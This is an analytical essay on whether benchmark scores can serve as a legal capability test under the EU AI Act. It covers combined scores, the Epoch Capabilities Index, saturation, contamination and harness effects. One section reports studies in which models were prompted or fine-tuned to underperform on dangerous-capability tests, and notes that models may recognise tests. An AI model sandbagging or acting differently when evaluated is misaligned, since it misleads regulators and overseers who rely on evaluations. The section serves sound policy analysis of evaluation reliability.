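Removing models made even less difference. With ten of the 33 removed at random, tau averaged 0.993 over 100 repetitions, and with 30 removed it was still 0.813. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", although in their annex they describe the analysis as preliminary and call for a more rigorous one.

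The results support using the method to rank models, but classifying them is harder. Tau counts all pairs equally, and the models in most pairs are far apart, such as o3-mini and Llama 2. A legal test would depend on the few models close to the threshold, whose order can change without much effect on tau.

Consider the smallest amount of noise, 2.5 points on each benchmark. The study describes its perturbations as big, but this one is smaller than the 3.5-point standard error on GPQA-diamond alone. If the noise on the four tests is independent, the standard deviation of the combined score is

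0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

Mistral Large is 0.051 below the threshold, so it would cross it in about 35 percent of repetitions. The threshold is GPT-4o's own score, so GPT-4o would fall below it about half the time. Tau would be around 0.97.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much for these two models. If the regulator dropped any one of MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond or HumanEval and kept the other weights in the formula, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o. MATH-level-5 is the only benchmark it could drop without changing their order. Rerunning the PCA would change the weights somewhat, but an equal-weight average gives the same results.

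A regulator could deal with this by treating scores within a margin around the threshold as uncertain and requiring more tests before deciding. The proposal has no such margin. Adding one would make the test fairer, but the regulator would then have to decide who bears the burden of proof when a score falls within it.

#### Faults in the data

The study acknowledges serious errors in its trial data. In the clearest case, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 models, with 7.1 percent on GPQA-diamond and a combined score of −2.658, because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer.

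Under the proposed screening, R1's score of 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro would have ended its assessment at the first step. The procedure for the question-and-answer tests specifies the prompting, temperature and number of runs, but not the token budget. A token limit that hardly affects a model with short answers can greatly lower the score of one that reasons at length, so testing both under the same conditions is not necessarily fair.

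Other results also look wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 8.3 percent on MMLU-Pro but 73.3 percent on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, has 80.5 percent on HumanEval and less than 3 percent on everything else. The study filled in a few missing results with PCA estimates, which may explain some of the oddities. According to the study, there may also be other special cases that it has not found.

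Each of these errors slightly changes every model's score, because the averages, spreads and weights in the formula are calculated from the results of all 33 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as an illustration and say that a real version would have to be "significantly more rigorous". The formula shows how a legal test could work, but its current numbers are not fit for use in one.

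### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The proposal needs a result for every model on every benchmark in the set. When the regulator replaces an old benchmark, it must therefore retest the earlier models or lose the comparison with them. Epoch AI's method, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), works with incomplete data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the researchers, which a regulator would have to bear in mind if it used the method to judge Google's models.

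The method places models and benchmarks on the same scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. As capability rises above difficulty, the score approaches 100 percent along an S-shaped curve.

The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to that difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

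To see how the method links tests, suppose that an easy, a medium and a hard test each have a slope of 0.1. A score of 90 percent on any of them then means the model's capability is 22 points above that test's difficulty.

- Model A gets 90 percent on the easy test and 50 percent on the medium one, so its capability equals the difficulty of the medium test.
- Model B gets 90 percent on the medium test and 50 percent on the hard one. It is therefore 22 points above A, and equal to the difficulty of the hard test.
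- Model C takes only the hard test and gets 90 percent, which puts it 22 points above B.

C is 44 points above A, although no test has been given to both. In practice the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

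#### The same models on both scales

Epoch AI published a list of ECI values based on data from 1 September 2026. It covers most of the models near the top of the JRC table:

| Model | Score from Hobbhahn and colleagues | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.107 | 141.5 | 138.6–142.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.108 | 129.1 | 122.9–130.7 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.993 | 129.4 | 125.0–131.2 |
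| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.942 | 128.8 | 124.4–130.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.658 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |

The index puts DeepSeek-R1 far above GPT-4o, which confirms that DeepSeek-R1's low score in the trial came from the test conditions. The index is no better than the JRC formula at separating GPT-4o from Mistral Large, because their scores differ by only 0.6 points and each has an interval about 6 points wide. It puts Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B slightly below GPT-4o, whereas the JRC formula puts it slightly above.

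The JRC table does not specify the version of GPT-4o. Epoch AI lists three versions, from May, August and November 2024, with scores of 128.8, 129.05 and 129.4. Qwen2.5-72B scores 129.07, above the first two and below the third, so a legal threshold would have to name the exact version of the reference model.

#### Latest values and their use in law

The highest value in the September list was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Two months later, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

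By then Epoch AI had switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72 percent. Such probabilities suit a legal test better than a single score, because a regulator could require, say, a 90 percent probability that a model matches the reference model. The regulator would still have to choose the percentage, and a high one would miss more frontier models.

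The index can also give separate scores for some skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra led overall and in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. A regulator that read "match or exceed" as applying to any single skill could use scores like these, although each score requires enough benchmarks in its field.

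The main legal weakness of the index is that a model's value can change. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a value of 166, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. All values come from one joint calculation, so Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly when new results arrive for other models. A provider's model could therefore enter or leave the class because someone had tested a competitor's model. Under the JRC proposal, the formula would stay fixed between updates, so a provider could calculate its model's result and rely on it.

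The values also depend on choices that would be easy to dispute in court. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A frontier test would need these benchmarks most. The current version replaces perfect scores with 99.9 percent before the calculation, and Tim H (2026) criticises its sensitivity to that choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

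The scores are also not all comparable. Some come from developers, who may report only their best results, and external sources often test different models under different conditions. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. That is reasonable for research, but a company facing legal duties could object that the calculation treats its carefully elicited score as equivalent to a rival's score obtained with less care.

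### Adopting a method and keeping it current

The European Commission (2025) says the JRC's studies informed the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the guidelines contain no formula or reference model. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted this or any similar method. Article 51 still included no benchmark in late July, and a delegated act adopted since then could normally have entered into force only after the three-month objection period.

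That waiting period would also make it hard to keep a method up to date. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to review the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. As the threshold rises, some older models would drop out of the class, and the Act has no clear procedure for this. If each update needed a delegated act, the objection period would take up at least half of every cycle, or all of it if the Parliament or the Council asked for an extension. The Commission might instead put only the method into a delegated act and publish the numbers separately, but a provider could question whether the Commission may change a legal threshold that way.

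Delays would matter because the frontier moves quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. The leading model in early February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2. By mid-August, at least twelve newer models from five companies had matched it, so a threshold set at that score in February would have covered all of them.

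## How reliable are the evaluations on which the test depends?

Even if the Commission updated a formula every six months, the result would be only as good as the scores that went into it. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), seven JRC researchers writing in their own names reviewed about 100 studies published between 2014 and 2024 and sorted the problems with benchmarks into nine groups. They concluded that benchmarks are "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily)" give policymakers the assurances they want. The review covers only studies that set out to criticise benchmarks, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

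How much a fault in an evaluation matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. The test in Article 51(1)(a) compares models with one another, so it can tolerate errors that affect every model equally, but not errors that favour some models over others. A claim that a model could help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on how other models score, so any large error can make it wrong, even one that affects every model equally.

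### Saturation

Once the best models get nearly every question right, a test can no longer rank them. ARC Prize runs a series of puzzle tests for AI called ARC-AGI. According to its *Results*, ten models released between June and November 2026 all scored 98.5 percent on the oldest test in the series. They include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, although Epoch AI's index puts Fable 5.2 well ahead of Fable 5.

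New tests can also become saturated within months. In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. A model has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reported that people could solve every game while frontier models scored under 1 percent. It described the test as the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence that its authors knew of.

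ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports benchmark scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent. On 2 September, GPT-6 scored 99.95 percent. By 17 November the three best scores were all above 99 percent, which meets the JRC proposal's definition of saturation. The benchmark separated the leading models for only a few months before that, because in the spring they all scored too close to zero.

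Models took a little longer to reach near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, gives the more exact figure of 97.6 percent and reports that the best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025.

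Saturation does little to weaken absolute claims about a model. A model that solves 97.6 percent of these problems is very good at mathematics, however other models score. Saturation does weaken comparisons between models, and how much depends on how one reads Article 3(64). If a model has to match the single best one, nearly every strong model qualifies on a saturated test. If the aim is only to separate a leading group from the rest, a saturated test may still work. Among models released since the start of October, for example, ARC Prize's table has four above 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and no others above 6 percent.

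The usual remedy is to replace old tests with harder ones, but this works only briefly. GPT-6 all but solved ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the benchmark launched. A test that is solved this quickly has little time to collect the 100 citations that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, and Eriksson and colleagues warn that citation counts are not enough to show which benchmarks to trust. A regulator that waited for general acceptance would risk adopting each test just when it could no longer rank the leading models.

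### Contamination

If a model's training data includes a test's questions, the model can score well by memorizing the answers. In a 2023 case that Eriksson and colleagues describe, researchers gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. It regularly solved those added before 5 September 2021 but none added later. The site rated all the problems as easy, so memorization is the most likely explanation.

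Evidence on current models is harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official testing software. Its official score, on games that ARC Prize does not publish, was 7.8 percent. Either contamination or easier public games would produce such a gap. To tell these apart, a tester needs public and hidden games that people find equally hard.

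Developers can also train on material that resembles a test without copying it. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully built fixed sets of questions become prone to this as developers expand training data to target them. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles gets better at such puzzles, but its score becomes a worse guide to how it would perform on other tasks.

The main ways to make memorising harder are to hide the questions or to keep writing new ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for example, described work on hundreds of new environments for ARC-AGI-3. Eriksson and colleagues are unsure how well such measures work. Disclosing the overlap between training data and tests might also help, but in an October 2024 study of 30 models, developers had reported it for only nine.

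Contamination distorts comparisons because it rarely affects all models equally. Suppose the reference model has memorized the answers to 20 of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond that it would otherwise have missed. Its score rises by about 10 percentage points, and an equally capable model that was not trained on the questions falls below the threshold. When an evaluation is used to judge whether a model is dangerous, contamination is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a threat, because it makes the model look more capable than it is.

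### Elicitation

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can change the score even more. It passes questions to the model, returns the answers and controls what the model can remember. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran it on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

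ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly affected the score with the adapted harness but changed it by 45 points with the standard one, where low effort scored lower than none.

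OpenAI had found a likely cause in July, while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show an effect in the same direction.

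The choice of harness can also make progress look larger than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had promoted the 99.9 percent score even though the same model scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's own software. The closest like-for-like comparison with GPT-5.6 shows a rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a large gain.

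The bigger problem for a relative test is that a harness can help some models more than others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with the adapted one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness. ARC Prize's table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent, presumably with an adapter for Anthropic's models. Fable 5.2 therefore leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 9 points with the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapted ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra were the reference model, whether Fable 5.2 matched it would depend on the harness.

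ARC Prize does not say in its table which harness produced each score, and it lists GPT-5.6's result from the standard harness in the same column as GPT-6.2's result from an adapted one. The gap between the models above 97 percent and those below 6 percent may therefore partly reflect differences in how ARC Prize tested them.

An assessment of whether a model is dangerous should rest on the best result anyone can get from it, because a person who wants to misuse the model can choose the harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools). A low score with a minimal harness is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

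ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately because they measure different things. That helps researchers, but a legal test has to use one result or have a rule for combining them. A standard harness tests all models in the same way but may understate what some of them can do. An adapted harness depends on the provider's help, which a provider close to the threshold would have little reason to give.

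A regulator could run both harnesses and use the higher score, but this would be expensive. Each of ARC Prize's Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000, while Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a limit of about $1,000 per benchmark. Outsiders may also struggle to repeat a test. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study that found only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results.

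### Does a score measure what its name suggests?

A model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Eriksson and colleagues describe one that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance dropped by more than 20 percent. The test had poor construct validity, meaning that the score did not measure the ability it was meant to measure.

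*Measuring what Matters* (2025) looks for this problem in 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks and offers a checklist for designing better benchmarks. The checklist can improve new tests, but a regulator also needs to know what existing scores measure.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, investigated this by comparing how different tests rank the same models. If two tests both measure reasoning, their rankings should be similar, and closer to each other than to the rankings from a test of knowledge. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight of the benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems.

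Models' scores on reasoning tests matched their scores on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched their scores on other reasoning tests. Summarisation was the only labelled capability whose scores were distinct from the rest. Answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. A single estimate of a model's ability predicted its answers on a reasoning test and a knowledge test almost as well as two separate estimates did.

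A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared tested concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers divided tests only into those graded by another language model and all others, a shared concept had no positive effect.

The clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The passage doesn't include that information, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias.

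Desai and colleagues found the same patterns in models released before and after October 2024. But they left out multi-turn tests, so the results may not apply to agent benchmarks. They also did not control for the general ability that raises a model's scores on all tests, which could hide real differences between reasoning and knowledge.

Poor labels are tolerable in a comparison of overall capability. If tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models similarly, it matters little which of them goes into a combined score. This supports Hobbhahn and colleagues better than the image-recognition study they cite does. A regulator should still mix scoring formats, because using only multiple-choice tests would favour models that are good at that format.

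Poor labels matter much more if "match or exceed" refers to any single skill, because the regulator would have to show that a test isolates that skill. They are also a serious problem for claims about danger, since a high score on biology questions is worrying only if it means the model could help someone in a laboratory.

### Is there one general capability?

The agreement between tests suggests that a single number might summarise a model's performance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind its index. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. A much weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance, was higher for models that were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness"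 because Claude models had the five highest scores on it.

The post offers two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one underlying ability, so that any improvement helps with everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities, which developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same either way. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for unrelated abilities, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

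Whether a model's abilities are related matters for the law, because if they aren't, a general score could miss a model that leads only in one dangerous skill. Epoch AI suggests checking whether results on an uncontaminated test of something unusual follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined what such a dominant factor represents. The thesis used results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. A conventional factor analysis, which is used to infer hidden abilities from scores, produced one factor that explained 72 percent of the variation the tasks had in common. The number of parameters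 in a model accounted for about 47 percent of the variation in that factor, so Kearns argues that the factor largely reflects model size.

If so, a capability score partly repeats what a regulator could learn from training compute, which depends on the number of parameters. But the number of parameters explained less than half of the variation in the factor, so the score would still add information.

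Kearns proposes a different model, in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect test scores along an S-shaped curve. The model also allows for errors specific to each test, such as confusing instructions. Principal component analysis, which Hobbhahn and colleagues use, does not separate such errors from the capability estimate. With the new model, Kearns found three main factors, which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, intuition about meaning, and multi-step reasoning.

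The evidence for this model is weaker than the thesis suggests. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve, not the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

Kearns also tested how well his model predicts new results. He held out one set of puzzles at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80 percent of its scores and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model and 1.47 for one based on principal components. His model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). The data included no closed AI models, so much of the frontier was missing.

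The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival evaluation method, objects to deriving abilities from such data at all. It argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling diverse tests, whereas AI models change every few months. The analysis also misses any ability that all the models in a sample have, or that none has, because such an ability explains none of the differences between them. Earlier studies found one, two or three factors, depending partly on which models and benchmarks they used. The team notes that Epoch AI's analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests.

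The objection matters less for a relative test, because an ability that all current models share can't help to rank them. Leaving out such an ability could be disastrous for claims about danger, though. If every frontier model could help someone make a pathogen, the analysis would find no factor for that ability. The objection still poses one problem for ranking, because an ability that only one new model has may hardly affect the general score.

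ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) defines the abilities in advance. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and several fields of knowledge. Each question gets a level on each scale according to how much of that ability it demands. A model's success rate at each level gives its ability profile. The scales can be extended with harder questions, so they do not saturate as a fixed set of questions does.

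Zhou and colleagues illustrated the method with 15 models and 63 tasks. They also tested it on types of task it had not seen. When a model solved one question and failed another, the method had given the solved question a higher chance of success in 73 to 85 percent of such pairs, depending on the model. Guessing would do so in 50 percent.

The team also compared what 14 benchmarks are said to measure with what their questions require. The highest validity was 40 percent, and nine benchmarks had a validity of 0 percent. MMLU-Pro, the first screening test in the JRC proposal, had a validity of 17 percent.

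The ADeLe Team is promoting its own method, and none of the 15 models it tested is more advanced than OpenAI's o1, which later models have far surpassed. A profile of 18 abilities can't show whether a model matches the frontier until someone decides how to combine the scores. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which applies ADeLe to the Act's lower boundary, proposes merging scores from four domains into a single measure of generality.

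One general score is therefore a reasonable approximation for separating the leading models from the rest, provided the regulator keeps the set of tests broad and up to date.

### Measuring capability and measuring risk

Risk depends on what a model can do, but also on what it tends to do, which safeguards it has and who can use it. A strong model might refuse to help with a cyberattack while a weaker one gives useful help. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another outside study for the JRC, recommends that classification consider both capability and harmful tendencies. Vanschoren also co-wrote the proposal for a combined capability score and presents the two approaches as complementary.

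Safety benchmarks test for harmful behaviour directly. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, uses prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal responses across 12 hazards. Many models fail more than 10 percent of its prompts. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to transfer money, which may show little about how well it would persuade a person.

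Evidence from Desai and colleagues suggests that safety scores are a weaker basis for law than capability scores. Tests with the same safety label often ranked models differently, and for some pairs of tests the rankings were nearly unrelated or reversed. This may be partly because a label such as "bias" covers several different things. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more with capability tests than with other tests under the same label, so a provider could present a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

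Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing to control costs. All general-purpose models would undergo cheap capability tests and some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a capability threshold or were meant for high-risk uses would also undergo the expensive safety tests, including those for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

This saves money but partly defeats the purpose of adding safety tests, which is to catch dangerous models that are not especially capable overall. A mediocre model that was unusually helpful with pathogens could fall below the capability threshold and never be tested on biology.

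Article 51(1)(a) avoids some of these difficulties by comparing capabilities alone. A regulator can apply it without deciding how often a model may give a harmful answer or how much harm would follow. But it can't distinguish a frontier model with strong safeguards from one with weak safeguards. Vanschoren considers tests by human experts essential for finding dangers that fixed questions miss, but such tests are more useful for managing the risks of a classified model than for ranking it against others.

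### Models that behave differently under test

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or didn't use it. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while doing as well as before on harmless ones. The researchers could also fine-tune models to hide particular abilities or reach a chosen score. A model may also recognise a test from its style and behave differently, even if nobody intended it to.

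Underperformance weakens both uses of evaluation. A candidate model that underperforms can stay out of the class, and a reference model that underperforms lowers the threshold for all other models. The result is false reassurance, which is worse than a false alarm in a test for danger.

Keeping some questions private helps a little. AI Luminate mixes public and private prompts so that developers can't train on all of them, but a model may still recognise the general form of a test. A regulator could also compare test results with how well a model works for paying customers, since a provider that hid an ability from them would make its product worse. That check is useful for programming or mathematics but much less useful for dangerous skills, which few customers have a legitimate reason to use.

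High scores are harder to fake than low ones. If a model solves new questions that nobody could have included in its training data, it has the ability to solve them. A regulator can therefore rely more on a high score that puts a model into the class than on a low score that keeps one out.

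## What happens when compute and measured capability disagree?

It is easier to prove that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations is capable than to prove that a model above that threshold is weak, because high scores are harder to fake than low ones. The Act deals with the capable model through designation and the weak one through rebuttal.

### Two models with opposite results

Two models in the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues show that such disagreements do happen. The study doesn't give their training compute, but the developers' published figures are enough to estimate it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

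6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The compute estimate for DeepSeek's model covers only the main training run, but to reach 10^25, DeepSeek would have had to use about twice that amount in addition, on work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Counting all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

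| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| GPQA-diamond | 35.9% | 55.1% |
| MATH-level-5 | 45.2% | 66.2% |
| HumanEval | 82.9% | 88.4% |
| Combined score | 0.523 | 1.827 |
| Compute presumption | in | out |
| Capability, with GPT-4o (0.993) as reference | out | in |

Llama took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and did worse on all four tests. Its combined score is 0.470 below the threshold, about 3.6 times as far as random noise of 2.5 points on each test would typically move it. DeepSeek-V3 is even further above the threshold, so this isn't a close call like the one between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. A faulty test setup could still have distorted either result, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, and Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their data as a proof of concept with "many known failures".

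The choice of reference model matters more than the noise. Seven models in the table, including GPT-4o, score between Llama and DeepSeek-V3, and with any of them as the reference, one of the two would still meet the test and the other would not. Neither would meet it if the reference were OpenAI's o1-preview, at 2.792, and both would if it were Claude 3 Opus, at 0.493.

One pair isn't enough to tell how common such disagreements are. Similar pairs are hard to find among the leading closed models of 2026 because the big labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

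### Arguing a weak model out of the class

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can argue in its notification either that its model doesn't match the most advanced models, or that it does but still poses no systemic risk.

The guidelines leave providers little room to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk. A provider can't rely on existing or planned safeguards, because the Commission considers that the model still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. This rules out the crash-test approach that Google wanted in 2023, though the provider can count the safeguards towards its duties under Article 55. The guidelines give no example of a highly capable model without systemic risk. A model that led the field only in translation might be one, if leading in a single skill is enough to meet the capability test.

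For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the obvious argument, which is about capability, would probably fail because of when Meta would have had to make it. If the rules had applied when Meta was planning the model, Meta would have had to notify the Commission before the main training run and support its case with forecasts. The Commission would then have compared those forecasts with the most advanced models of the time. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in early 2024, scored slightly lower than Llama in the JRC trial, so an accurate forecast would have put Llama roughly level with one of the leading models. The Commission would also have considered that the planned compute was nearly four times the threshold.

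Llama fell clearly behind only as other companies released better models. By then Meta would have missed its chance to rebut the presumption, because Article 52 doesn't let a provider try again on the ground that its competitors have moved ahead. Rebuttal therefore works best for a model that its developer expects, before training, to be mediocre. Few companies plan to spend millions on such a model, although some might if they were building a narrow specialist model or using an inefficient training method.

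#### Who decides, and what applies in the meantime

The Commission decides whether to accept the arguments. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Under the guidelines, before the Commission rejects the arguments, it must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear the provider's response and let it see the file, subject to the protection of business secrets. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision.

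Those reasons could be the first official account of how "match or exceed" applies to a real model. But because the provider bears the burden of producing evidence, the Commission could reject a thin set of forecasts without explaining where the frontier lies.

The heavier duties apply in the meantime. A training run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations passes the threshold about a quarter of the way through. Meta would have had to treat Llama as a model with systemic risk from that point, well before release, unless the Commission had already accepted its arguments.

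The European Commission can also reconsider a rebuttal it has accepted. The provider must notify it again after a substantial change, which would presumably include a finished model doing much better than forecast. The provider must also do so if it becomes known that the original information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then turn the acceptance into a rejection. This is a reasonable safeguard against providers who present artificially low scores, but it works only if someone discovers the problem. The Commission can also designate the model later under the annex criteria, even if the provider's original case was sound.

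### Designating a capable model below the threshold

DeepSeek-V3 is the opposite case. If the capability test binds providers below the compute threshold, the model may have been in the systemic-risk class from the start, without any official decision confirming it. The Commission would have to designate the model to settle the matter.

Benchmarks and evaluations are one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The others are the number of parameters, the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, reach in the EU market and the number of registered end users. The annex sets no weights or minimum scores. Under Recital 111 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*), designation rests on an "overall assessment", so a model doesn't have to satisfy every criterion.

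In practice, test results would have to do most of the work for a model like DeepSeek-V3. The criteria that describe what went into a model give a poor picture of it:

| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3 compared with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Parameters | more in total, but less than a tenth as many active at once |
| Training data | slightly fewer tokens |
| Training compute | less than a tenth |
| Benchmarks | higher on all four tests |

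A regulator looking only at the first three rows would probably choose Llama. The parameter count is especially unhelpful because the annex doesn't specify whether to count all parameters or only the active ones. Data quality might help explain DeepSeek-V3's scores, but outsiders usually know little about it.

The four tests in the JRC trial would also be a narrow basis for a decision. The annex mentions autonomy, and question-and-answer tests reveal little about it, so the Commission would also want results from agent tests.

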